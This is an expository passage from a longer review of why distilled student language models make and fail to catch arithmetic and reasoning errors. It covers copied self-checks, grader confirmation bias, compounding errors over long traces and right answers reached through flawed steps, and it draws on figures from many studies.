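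*Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) found that calculation errors made up more than half of the errors in LLaMA-7B's failed attempts at multi-step arithmetic, even after supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions. Reviewers examined 50 failed attempts and did not count a later step as an error if it correctly used an earlier wrong number. If 844 were the wrong number, for example, 844 − 17 = 827 would not have counted as a second error. LLaMA-7B also often added or dropped terms from earlier lines, which a calculator would not have prevented.

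Arithmetic is not always the main problem for small models. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024) found 17 errors of logic, 14 of comprehension and eight of calculation among 42 errors on GSM8K. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, six of 28 errors were in calculation.

These shares are hard to compare because each depends on what else the model gets wrong. A student that misreads fewer questions will have a larger share of calculation errors even if its arithmetic stays the same. *Masked Thought* suggests this explanation for its own results, in which misunderstandings and incoherent steps became less common after training but the share of minor errors rose.

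The labels can be unreliable too, especially when a model assigns them, as GPT-4 did for *Masked Thought*. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often mistook other errors for calculation errors.

### Does SFT cause the arithmetic errors?

Those error counts describe students after SFT, so they can't show whether the training caused the errors. The students probably made many of these errors before training. The models that Bolton and colleagues tested got between 39 and 75 percent of the products wrong without any distillation by the researchers. In the LLaMA-7B comparison, calculation errors also made up more than half of the errors from Codex, a larger OpenAI model that was only prompted with examples.

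A short round of SFT is also unlikely to rebuild arithmetic, given how it develops during general training. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout that training and found that its arithmetic heuristics formed gradually. The heuristics present at the end of training already accounted for most of the heuristics' effect in earlier versions. However, the researchers did not test SFT, and a large enough set of arithmetic examples might still improve or damage these heuristics.

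The best before-and-after evidence is the GSM8K audit by Jiang and colleagues, in which the share of wrong steps rose after SFT. The student's final-answer accuracy barely changed, from 92.4 to 92.6 percent. Its solutions shortened from an average of 8.9 steps to 6.3, close to the teacher's 6.5.

| Qwen3-8B on 1,319 GSM8K problems | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps judged correct | 10,822 | 6,415 |
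| Steps judged wrong | 781 | 818 |
| Steps the judge could not decide | 80 | 1,125 |

The number of steps judged wrong rose by only 37, or less than 5 percent, so most of the increase in the error rate came from the drop in the total number of steps. Some of the new steps may also have combined work that the student used to split over several lines, which would make each of them more likely to contain an error.

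The error rate would have risen by 3.1 percentage points if all the undecided steps were correct, and by 15.9 if all were wrong. The audit also covered invalid algebra, misapplied formulas and faulty inferences, so it doesn't isolate arithmetic. It gives reasonable evidence that the student's steps became less reliable, but weak evidence that its arithmetic did.

Misra and colleagues showed that SFT can teach wrong mathematics when the training text contains consistent mistakes. Random digits do much less harm. The Countdown traces that Xu and Wang started from contained some wrong calculations, but their results don't separate the effect of those calculations from the student's existing weakness.

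Training on long traces can also give a student more chances to make mistakes, even if its error rate per calculation stays the same. In Li and colleagues' step-shuffling experiment, even SFT on the correct traces made AIME responses many times longer. Jiang and colleagues' student's responses became shorter because its teacher wrote shorter solutions. The effect on arithmetic depends on what the extra text contains. Another attempt at the problem adds calculations that could go wrong, whereas writing out partial products makes each calculation easier.

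A teacher's solutions may also use steps that are too large for the student. A strong teacher can often write 24 × 36 = 864 directly, and a student that imitates it learns to leave out the partial products too. If the student can't reliably do the multiplication in one step, it would probably learn more from a teacher that writes 24 × 30 = 720 and 24 × 6 = 144 first.

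## Verification steps that do not verify

A student that writes 24 × 36 = 844 in the pencil problem can still reach the right answer if it catches the mistake before it finishes. Teachers often write in their reasoning traces that they are checking their work, and students learn to write this too. Whether it helps depends on the calculation that follows.

### What a working check needs

A check works when the model derives the result, or some property of it, by a second method that could give a different answer, and changes course if the two disagree. The table applies four checks to two wrong products, 844 and 846. The correct product is 864, so 846 has the right digits with the last two swapped.

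| Check | 844 | 846 |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit: 4 × 6 = 24, so the product must end in 4 | passes | fails |
| Casting out nines: 36 is divisible by 9, so the product's digits must add up to a multiple of 9 | fails (16) | passes (18) |
| Another calculation: 25 × 36 = 900, and 900 − 36 = 864 | fails | fails |
| Repeating the line and adding "Yes, that's correct" | passes | passes |

The last-digit check misses any error that is a multiple of 10, so it would accept 844 when the correct answer is 864. Casting out nines misses any error that is a multiple of 9, so it would accept 846. Repeating the line misses every error. This is a copied check, in which the model uses the wording of a check but only restates the result and approves it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes passages of this kind, some of which only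 repeat an earlier conclusion.

When a check disagrees with the original answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose the student correctly wrote 864 for 24 × 36, then checked it with partial products and miscalculated 24 × 6 as 124. It would get 720 + 124 = 844, and if it switched to that number, it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before checking, *d* the share of wrong answers that checking corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

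$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,d - a\,h$$

If 80 percent of a student model's first answers are right, checking improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it makes wrong. When the student copies only the form of the teacher's check, both shares are zero because the check never changes an answer, so accuracy stays the same.

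A program's output or a known answer can provide an independent check on the model's work. Without one, the model has to judge its own work. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that asking a model to critique and revise its output does not improve its reasoning when nothing external indicates which answers need revising.

### How often checks change an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answer after first reaching one. The study collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five mathematics tests and used another model to find every line that gave a candidate answer. It calls everything after the first candidate "reflection". More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer.

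Four of the eight models were distilled students. The last column below is the net gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 percent |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7 percent |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | distilled | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8 percent |
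| Qwen3-8B | distilled | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 percent |
| MiMo-7B-RL | reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 percent |
| gpt-oss-20b | reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 percent |
| Magistral-Small | reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 percent |

Three of the four students repaired a smaller share of their errors than any model trained with reinforcement learning. But the models differ in many other ways, and Qwen3-8B repaired the largest share of all.

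Reflection sometimes lowered accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3 to 52.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8 to 90.7 on the AMC.

Checks in the middle of a trace also mostly confirm the existing result. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps of four models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and separated "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which test an existing result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40 to 58 percent of reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85 to 95 percent of those changed nothing. Reflection was most frequent on MATH-500, the easier test, where a model presumably has fewer errors to find. Suppressing rechecks that had rarely helped in similar situations cut token use by up to 20.3 percent at about the same accuracy.

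Checks that confirm most results may still be working, because a perfect check also confirms every right result. A better test is whether a model's verdicts track the quality of its steps, and *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that to some extent they do. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b, a judge model rated as correct 78.1 percent of the steps that the reasoning model approved, 66.2 percent of those it was unsure about and 45.6 percent of those it doubted. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84 percent of the new versions were correct, compared with 64 percent of the originals. The corrections helped on balance, although many seem to have replaced a step that was already sound. These three models are teachers rather than students, and the researchers warn that distilled models may behave differently.

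Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of more checking in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They removed the final answer from finished traces, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue. They repeated this up to 40 times on AIME problems, and the models they tested included three of DeepSeek's distilled students.

DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong to right, so its accuracy fell. The 14- and 32-billion-weight students improved over the first few rounds and then fluctuated. They kept 70 and 72 percent of their wrong original answers. QwQ, which is not one of DeepSeek's students, kept only 32 percent of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy also fell. Changing answers readily does not help a model unless it has some evidence about which ones to change.

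Distillation may still improve checking. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) used phrases such as "Wait!" to force models to reconsider their wrong answers, and most models corrected fewer than 5 percent of them. Without this prompting, two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reflected more often and more accurately than the other models.

### Computing a sum and judging one

Copied checks may miss errors partly because of how small models judge arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four ordinary instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, none of them distilled on reasoning traces. Each prompt contained a short solution to a problem such as 5 + 8, and the model had to complete a statement that the solution was valid or invalid, without writing out any working.

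All four models gave the correct sum every time when the prompt stopped at the equals sign. How well they judged a finished solution depended on where the error was. Each pair contained one flawed and one sound solution, and the figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model judged both correctly.

| Model | "5 + 8 = 16", then "13 apples" | "5 + 8 = 16", then "16 apples" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
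| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 41.0 |

The models usually detected the mismatch between 16 and 13, but they seldom detected the error when the solution repeated 16. The researchers traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits in the two places agree. They took the attention patterns of six such heads from a prompt with mismatched numbers and inserted them while Qwen2.5-1.5B processed a prompt with the repeated error. The model then detected far more of the errors. Changing six other heads did not have this effect.

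The correct sum could be read from the model's internal values only in higher layers, after the comparison had happened. Copying those values from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 points. Similar changes also significantly improved two of the other three models.

This mechanism would miss an error that the check merely copies. If the student writes "24 × 36 = 844" a second time, the two copies of 844 match, and comparing digits reveals nothing wrong. If it writes out 720 + 144 = 864 instead, the right number appears in the text and can be compared with 844. The experiments covered only sums of two single digits, so it is a guess that the same mechanism operates in long traces. There is some evidence that small models can do better. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gave Qwen-3-4B-Instruct chains of arithmetic with one inserted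 error, and the model often identified the exact step.

### Approving bad steps that lead to right answers

Large models have a related weakness when they judge solutions to problems they can easily solve. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading models to grade solutions with right answers but damaged reasoning. The models included DeepSeek-R1, GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so they are closer to teachers than to students. The researchers shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a premise from the question, or had another model write a circular argument. The models graded each solution out of 3 points, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

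All nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems and gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions. In the damaged solutions, OpenAI's o1 noticed the flaw 25.2 percent of the time, GPT 5 51.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4 percent. The models caught most circular arguments, but many approved solutions with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

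Graders had instructions to mark these flaws down, but they may still have filled in a missing step themselves. The researchers also tested 195 people on easier problems. These participants solved 80.8 percent of the problems and noticed 74.5 percent of the flaws, but they too were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution asserts that there must be 20 trucks and cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with showing that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60. The solution never derives the 20, though the grade has some basis because the solution mentions that 20, when doubled for the cars, completes the set.

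Sun and colleagues attribute such errors partly to "answer confirmation bias", in which the model works out the answer itself and checks the steps less strictly if its answer matches the one given. To test this in four open models, they took damaged solutions that the models had approved and replaced the models' internal values at the answer with those for a number one higher, leaving the written steps unchanged. This flipped between 52 and 86 percent of the verdicts. The flips show that the approval had depended heavily on the answer, although rejecting a solution for a wrong answer is not itself a mistake. Two of the four were small Qwen3 models, from the same family as the Qwen3-8B that Kang and colleagues count as distilled.

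A student that solved the pencil problem again and compared answers would catch the error in 844 if it got 864 the second time. Comparing answers would miss a bad step in a solution that still reaches the right answer, and such solutions also pass the answer filter used to build training sets. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check the steps and ran it on a widely used set of DeepSeek-R1 traces filtered by final answer. They estimate that about 7 percent of the traces contained flawed reasoning.

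### Does the training data teach approval?

Traces with right answers may teach students to approve their work because most checks in them end in approval. Suppose that nine out of ten do. A student can give approval a probability of 0.9 every time, whatever the preceding line contains, and its average loss on the verdict will be

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

Perfect checking would save only that 0.33 per check, in a trace that may run to thousands of tokens. The habit of approving is also much easier to learn, because it is the same for every problem. The opening cue is easier to learn too, because it rarely varies. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for a list of phrases that signal reflection, and "wait" accounted for 97.2 percent of the cases it found.

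Most of the teacher's approvals are probably correct, since a strong model makes few mistakes and the filter removes traces with wrong final answers. A weaker student makes more mistakes, so if it approved its work at the same rate, it would accept more of them.

Kang and colleagues tested two predictions of this account. If students learn to check from examples of checking, more reflection in the training data should make them better at correcting themselves. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of the data, cutting the traces after the first through the sixth candidate answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

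Students trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest, although the longest version covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for 0.3, even though the students wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflection for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the additional text shows students more ways to solve each problem. If so, a passage that only confirms the teacher's answer may still teach the student some mathematics.

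Weak correction also occurs with reinforcement learning, not just SFT. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by at most 0.3 points.

The second prediction is that traces containing caught errors should teach correction better than traces that only confirm answers. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers collected one trace in which Qwen3-8B replaced a wrong answer with the right one and another in which every candidate answer was right, then varied the mix of the two in the training data. When no training traces contained caught errors, Llama followed a wrong candidate with a right one 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent when every trace contained one. For Qwen the figures were 4.1 and 3.6 percent. The mix also had little effect on accuracy.

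This counts against the idea that a shortage of caught errors is the main problem, but the test had limits. A trace qualified with only one caught error, so its other checks could still have ended in approval. The measure also combines noticing an error with fixing it, so a student that correctly doubted its answer but couldn't find a better one would show no improvement.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a much larger effect of training. He placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer. In his example, a model that appears to have written that 1 + 1 is 3 simply stops, but it corrects a user who makes the same claim. He calls the relative loss a blind spot:

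$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own response})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without special training in reasoning. The table below gives it, in percent, before and after training on traces from reasoning models. GPT-4.1 wrote the GSM8K errors, and the last column uses real mistakes from model-written solutions.

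| Model after training | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,306 traces | 83 → 9 | 97 → 35 | 89 → 21 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83 → 49 | 97 → 13 | 89 → 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46 → 11 | 69 → −3 | 32 → −5 |

More than 98 percent of the 5,306 traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of going back over its work. Even so, large gaps remained. On the trivial questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 90.6 percent of the time when the user's message contained the error, but only 46.2 percent when its own response did.

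Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without further training. The word can prompt a real correction there, unlike the misplaced "Wait" that begins responses after training on shuffled steps. But Tsui added it only after known errors, so he couldn't measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer, as Zeng and colleagues' smallest student often did.

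The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments had different starting points. Tsui's models had seen few examples of correction, and the training gave them the habit. When Kang and colleagues varied the share of traces with caught errors, every trace contained reflection after its first answer, so every student could learn the habit. Their experiment therefore tested only what more caught errors would add.

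The errors also differed. Tsui inserted mistakes that the model had not made itself, and it could often recognize them. When he put errors that models had made and left uncorrected in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The correction rates among Kang and colleagues' students were similar, at about 4 to 6 percent, although the measures are different. SFT can apparently teach a student to recheck its work, but the student often still can't recognize the error.

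Practice on errors closer to the student's own might help with that. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025), models had to find and correct errors during debates. A student trained on those debates could later improve its own answers, but only if the training data included the self-reflection and feedback. *OPD-Aha* (2026) trained a student on text it had written itself (on-policy training), using problems that combine images and text. Early in training, the student became more likely to write reflection words at every position the researchers examined. Later, the increase faded where no reflection was called for but remained high just before the student reconsidered.

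## How one wrong step changes the final answer

If no check catches the error 24 × 36 = 844 in the pencil problem, the student predicts its next tokens from text that includes the wrong product. Nothing marks 844 as less reliable than the 24 and the 36 in the question.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a case from SVAMP in which a distilled student followed its teacher's steps closely but computed 28 × 4 as 56 instead of 112, so its final answer was wrong. The student's output still scored high on fidelity to the teacher's output.

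### What a small error rate does over many steps

Suppose an answer depends on *n* steps, and the student gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. If any error makes the answer wrong, then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = p^n$$

Suppose a student makes a mistake in one of every 50 steps on average. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the final answer wrong, the probability of solving a 30-step problem is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the student would fail almost half of these problems.

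If a share *p* of steps are right, and checking corrects a share *d* of the wrong steps but spoils a share *h* of the right ones, the share of right steps becomes *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*d*.

| Checks | Accuracy per step | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Catch no errors and spoil nothing | 98.0 percent | 55 percent |
| Correct half of the errors, spoil nothing | 99.0 percent | 74 percent |
| Correct half of the errors, spoil 1 percent of right steps | 98.0 percent | 55 percent |
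| Correct half of the errors, spoil 2 percent of right steps | 97.0 percent | 41 percent |

There are 49 right steps for every wrong one, so correcting half of the wrong steps while spoiling 1% of the right ones leaves almost as many errors as before.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before a model fails half the time. At 98 percent accuracy per step the limit is about 34 steps, and at 99 percent it is about 69, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The paper offers the calculation only as an illustration, because it assumes that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself.

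Real traces don't fit the assumptions that every step is equally likely to be wrong and that the answer depends on every step, and the difference sometimes favors the student. A student that makes no errors on half of its problems and gets 96 percent of steps right on the other half still averages 98 percent, but it completes 65 percent of 30-step solutions without an error, compared with 55 percent if its accuracy were 98 percent on every step. Many traces also contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on, such as abandoned attempts.

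Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models keep a running total. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a list and add it. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then replaced the earlier turns with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Inherited errors can't explain this, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

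Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were not. That is encouraging for student models that write long traces, although the researchers planted the errors in earlier turns, not in the trace the model was writing.

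The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only goes up by one each time, stayed correct where the running total failed.

### Teacher prefixes and student prefixes

SFT gives a student little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Teacher forcing trains it to write "− 17" after the teacher's 864, but at test time it continues from its own text, which may contain 844 instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It arises in off-policy training, where a student learns from text that another model wrote. A teacher's long traces contain some errors and their corrections, but a weaker student makes different errors.

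*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) argues that a student trained only on correct solutions cannot reliably recover once it departs from them. It also argues that the first few steps of a correction are the hardest, because later steps continue from text that is correct again.

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound because the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound for an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. Up to a constant factor, it is

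$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \min(H, \; \epsilon H^2)$$

The left side is how much less reward the learner collects than the expert over *H* steps, with at most one unit available per step. Here, *ε* is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert reached.

In the worst case, the expected loss grows with the square of the number of steps, *H*, because one mistake can ruin every step after it. A learner has a probability of about *ε* of making its first mistake at any given step. If it never recovers, it loses all the remaining steps, about *H*/2 on average. Summed over all *H* steps, the expected loss is roughly *εH*²/2.

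If a learner had a 2 percent chance of error at each step and never recovered, it would get an average of 7.7 steps wrong in a 30-step solution and 25.6 in a 60-step one, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would get only 0.6 and 1.2 steps wrong, respectively.

The bound applies only loosely to mathematical text. It is a worst-case limit that adds a penalty for every step after a mistake, whereas a mathematics test usually gives one mark for the final answer. The chance that a student departs from the teacher's solution at least once is at most *εH*, which grows with the solution's length rather than its square. A departure from the teacher's wording also need not be an error, since "so we get 864" means the same as "this gives 864".

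Most importantly, a student model can often recover from a wrong step. A self-driving car that has left the road may never see a familiar view again, but a student that has written the wrong product, 844, still has the question in its context and can redo the multiplication. The square law is therefore a reason to worry about long traces, but it doesn't predict how fast accuracy falls as they get longer.

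Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for the mismatch in a distilled student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after a teacher's text. The gap widened as the text got longer. They interpret this as errors accumulating, but two correct solutions also diverge as they get longer, so the gap doesn't show how much of it came from errors.

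*DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that separates the effect of the student's own prefixes from its general distance from the teacher:

$$\text{excess error}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}$$

*R*(*l*) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over *l* tokens of its own writing, and *ε*(*l*) is its average divergence per token on the teacher's text. If the student diverges by 0.1 per token on the teacher's text, the same rate would give a total of 100 over 1,000 tokens of its own. If the actual total is 130, the excess is 30 percent. This excess measures distance from the teacher, and a student can diverge from its teacher and still be right.

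### Planting errors in correct traces

A more direct test is to put an error into a correct trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine reasoning models, including several of DeepSeek's distilled students. They chose 600 olympiad problems that every model had solved and cut each correct trace at five points. At each cut they inserted one wrong step, written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and had the model that wrote the trace continue eight times. By their main measure, a trace recovers if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer.

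For comparison, they also inserted a correct step by the same writer, or had that writer reword everything up to the cut. The table gives the percentage of traces that recovered after a change 10 percent of the way through.

| Distilled student | Correct step inserted | Wrong step inserted | Trace so far reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 79.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 77.9 |
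| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 86.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 81.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 83.2 |

The smallest student failed to recover from a wrong step in 18.4 percent of cases, but it also failed in 14.9 percent of cases after a correct step, so only about 3.5 percentage points of the failures are attributable to the error itself. For the other students, the difference was between 0.2 and 1.6 points. Errors planted later did less harm overall, and when the error came 90 percent of the way through, even the smallest student recovered 93.3 percent of the time.

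Rewording sound reasoning did more damage than inserting a false step. About 15 percent of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with about 8 percent after rewording. Most of the distilled students also wrote much shorter traces after an early rewording. A judge model found the reasoning unchanged in 93 of 100 reworded mathematics traces, so lost content probably explains at most part of the damage. Phrases such as "wait" seem to help these students recover, even though they belong to the surface template.

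Repeated errors did more harm than a single one. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest student's accuracy fell from 63 percent after one error to 46 percent after five, and the 7-billion-weight student's fell from 94 to 85 percent. If each error had independently cut accuracy by the same proportion as the first, the smallest student would have fallen to about 10 percent. Most likely, some problems were easy enough for it to solve no matter how many errors were inserted.

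In another test, one model continued another's trace after an intervention. The smallest student recovered 65.3 percent of the time when continuing its own traces and 67.1 percent when continuing those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ recovered 97.1 percent of the time when continuing the student's traces. If unfamiliar prefixes were the student's main problem, the gap between the two models should have been smaller. But all the traces were correct up to the intervention, so the comparison doesn't cover prefixes full of the student's own mistakes.

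These rates probably overstate how often models recover in ordinary use. Every model had already solved every problem, and the planted errors came from a different model instructed to be wrong. Tsui's results showed that models catch few of the errors they have made and left uncorrected.

### Repairing the first error in a failed trace

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a model's own mistakes, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed traces. More than 60 percent of these errors came after the 50th step, so the mistake that ruins the answer often follows a long stretch of sound reasoning.

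The next experiment used 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared its failed trace with a human solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It then continued 32 times from each of several starting points, without seeing the human solution.

| Starting point | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
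| Correct steps plus the original wrong step | 0.07 percent | 29 |
| Correct steps only | 0.07 percent | 31 |
| Correct steps plus a replacement written without the human solution | 0.17 percent | 47 |
| Correct steps plus a replacement written with the human solution | 1.56 percent | 80 |

Replacing the first wrong step made success 22 times as likely, so that error decided some of the answers. Removing the step without replacing it made almost no difference, presumably because the model made the same mistake again or another one soon after. On these problems, the first error was more a sign that the model didn't know how to continue than a random slip.

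Much of the gain also came from seeing the human solution. The researchers discarded replacements that gave away the final answer, but a good next step can still act as a hint. More than 98 percent of attempts failed even with the best replacements, so the model usually made other errors later. The problems were extremely hard for this model, whereas every model could solve those that von Recum and colleagues used. A typical problem is probably between these two in difficulty, so that one wrong step changes the answer more often than in the first experiment and one repair helps more than in the second.

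### Right answers after wrong steps

In the pencil problem, right and wrong steps can combine with right and wrong answers in four ways.

| Steps | Answer | What the student writes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24 × 36 = 864, 864 − 17 = 847. Answer: 847 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 × 36 = 864, 864 − 17 = 847. Answer: 874 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 × 36 = 844, 844 − 17 = 827. Answer: 827 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 × 36 = 844, 844 − 17 = 847. Answer: 847 |

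In the last row, the first error makes the result 20 too low and the second makes it 20 too high. We can't tell from the trace alone whether the two errors canceled by chance or the student got 847 some other way and wrote it regardless of the previous line.

On Puduppully and colleagues' word problems, even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a right answer through an invalid trace. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in its training data, 0.5 percent of its right answers came from invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23. At 23 operations, the model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7 percent of all problems, a right answer with an invalid trace on 18.3 percent, and a wrong answer on 42 percent.

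Of those 750 right answers with invalid traces, 352 had traces too garbled for the checking program to parse. Another 377 had a step that used the wrong quantity. The program found no arithmetic errors in the traces it could parse, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed these 377.

In these problems, a wrong step is unusually likely to still lead to the right final answer. With arithmetic modulo 23, a wrong quantity often has the same value as the right one, and multiplying by zero removes any earlier error. In ordinary arithmetic, a smaller share of the final answers would probably be right after a wrong step.

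In the question-answering experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, the distilled students gave a right answer with a wrong trace in 26, 33 and 72 percent of cases on three datasets. Those students could often answer without a trace, so the figures are a poor guide to mathematics.

The medical audit by Jiang and colleagues helps explain how answers can improve while steps get worse. Distillation turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the second most common answer before training, so a modest shift between options was enough to change the result, even without sound steps. On the questions where the right option had been second, the share of wrong steps rose by 19.3 percentage points.

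Distillation seems to have made the student depend more on what it wrote, even though more of what it wrote was false. To test whether the student picks an answer first and then writes a justification, Jiang and colleagues made the model answer before it had written any of its trace. Its probability for the answer at that point was 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 after, and the distilled model settled on an answer later in the trace.

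For mathematics, the most detailed evidence comes from a model trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people examine right answers with faulty reasoning from a version of Qwen3-4B. They counted 131 faults of six kinds:

- In 22, the numbers happened to work out, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.
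- In 15, the error didn't affect the answer, as when a solution finds −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value.
- In 21, the model suddenly wrote a correct result that didn't follow from anything before it. The researchers call these "miracle steps".
- The other 73 were gaps in the argument, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero, or testing a few cases and assuming that the rule always holds.

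More than half of the faults were missing justifications, which a stricter or looser grader might count differently. For example, the human graders in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Model graders have a different problem, the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues found.

Miracle steps are the clearest sign that a model has an answer it didn't derive in writing. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews earlier work that also found signs of this. When researchers cut a trace short and forced an answer, the answer often stayed the same, and on easy problems models had reached it well before the trace ended.

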